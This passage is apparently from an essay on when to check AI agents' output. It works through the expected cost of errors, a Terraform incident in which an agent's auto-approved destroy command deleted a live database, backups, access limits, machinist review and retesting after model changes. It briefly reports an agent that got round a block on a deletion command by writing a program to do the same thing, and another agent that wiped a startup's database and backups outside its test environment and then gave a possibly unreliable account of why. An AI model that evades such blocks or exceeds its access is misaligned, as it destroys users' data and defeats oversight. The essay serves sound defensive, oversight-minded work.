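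The command ran without a review of what it would delete. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes a preview that lists the proposed deletions without making them. The ordinary destroy command also shows this list and waits for someone to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

A quick look at the list might not have been enough. Terraform had created the duplicates from the same files as the originals, so many of the names would have been the same. A reviewer would have had to compare the listed database's identifier with the live one's, or ask why the list was longer than expected. But either check takes minutes, and Grigorev had already noticed a problem once that evening because a list was unexpectedly long.

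Grigorev teaches Terraform, so lack of expertise was not the problem. He takes responsibility for the incident and says he relied too heavily on the agent. He thinks he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he would have known he was unpacking the live state file into the working folder.

### Backups and limits on access

A preview makes an error less likely to go undetected. Other precautions reduce L, the damage an error does. If independent backups reduced the loss in the worked example from $5,000 to $500, the infrastructure change would be worth $40 without a check and $65 with one. At 90% accuracy, unchecked use is worthwhile whenever an error costs less than $900.

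The backups have to survive the error. AWS's reference page *DeleteDBInstance* warns that deleting a database also permanently deletes its automatic backups, though manual backups remain. Grigorev was lucky that Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Another AWS page says only that recovery might be possible for up to six days.

Grigorev now exports a backup every night to storage that Terraform does not manage. For a while after the incident, a program also built a new database from each night's backup and ran a simple query on it. Such a test matters because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

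Grigorev also turned on deletion protection. Amazon will not delete a database while this setting is on, but anyone with sufficient access can turn it off, possibly including the agent. Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a short program to do the same thing. He concludes that the safest limit is to give an agent no access to the live system.

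A second incident, in April 2026, supports this. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that an agent deleted a storage volume while trying to fix a login problem in a company's test environment. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only that environment and had not read the provider's documentation. Agents' explanations of their own behaviour are not always reliable, but the guess would have done no harm if the agent's credentials had worked only in the test environment.

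Limiting access takes time and money. A large team can keep test and live systems in separate cloud accounts and require a second person to approve changes. Grigorev works alone and decided this would be excessive. After the incident, he first stopped the agent from running Terraform commands. He later put the new website in its own project but kept it in the same Amazon account.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, make up only 0.8% of agents' actions. The estimate is based on Claude's classifications of a sample of nearly a million actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make it practical to ask for approval only in those jobs.

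Rare disasters are easy to miss when L is a single figure. Suppose 99 errors out of 100 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $401,000. The average is $5,000, but a team that has seen only the small errors would estimate it at $1,000. On that figure, unchecked use would lose $10 per job instead of $410. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

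### Asking a machinist

A workshop has no equivalent of Terraform's preview for most physical plans. A simulator like *MillBill*'s can catch a bad cutter path but not a bad clamp, so d depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the check. Amodo's test showed that asking the model to review its own plan is no substitute for such a check.

The most promising check is review by someone who has done similar work, such as Karvonen, who saw the problem with using a tailstock on the brass part. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors machinists catch in a model's plans, so the best numbers come from software. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the planted defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests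 that knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with the tool.

In the worked example, paying a machinist $30 for a check that catches 90% of errors would raise the value of the physical plan from −$460 to $10. The plan would break even if the check cost $40, so a short conversation before anyone cuts metal might be worthwhile, but a full redesign would not.

As with the billing program, specific questions are likely to find more than a general request to look the plan over. The mistakes in Karvonen's and Amodo's trials suggest some:

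- What holds the part at each step, and does it cover the place where the next cut or hole should go?
- How far does the part stick out, and what will stop it from bending?
- Does the part need to be turned over or supported, and does the plan include that step?
- Has the machinist reset the position readout after cutting the end of the bar?

The workshop can also reduce the loss by trying the plan on a spare bar of the same brass before using an expensive piece. A mistake then wastes a little brass and perhaps a cutter. But a collision can still damage the machine or hurt someone, so a plan that might cause one needs to be checked even before a trial cut.

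### Testing again when the model changes

Every figure for p applies to one version of a model and the specific software around it. GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot far better than GPT-5.5 did through the same interface, so a workshop that rejected the older model can't assume the newer one is just as bad. A newer model can also do worse, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it supervised a trained robot controller.

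The software can change without a new model. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic compares its automatic reviewer with OpenAI's, but notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which might change the results.

Prunty and colleagues point out that the demands of a job change much more slowly than the abilities of AI systems. A team can therefore reuse its collection of past jobs to test each new model, as long as it keeps the answers private so that they do not end up in training data. Repeating the tests takes little effort for network edits, but for machining plans it takes a machinist's time. A workshop might therefore start with the few plans that the old model got wrong, and test the rest only if the new model gets those right.
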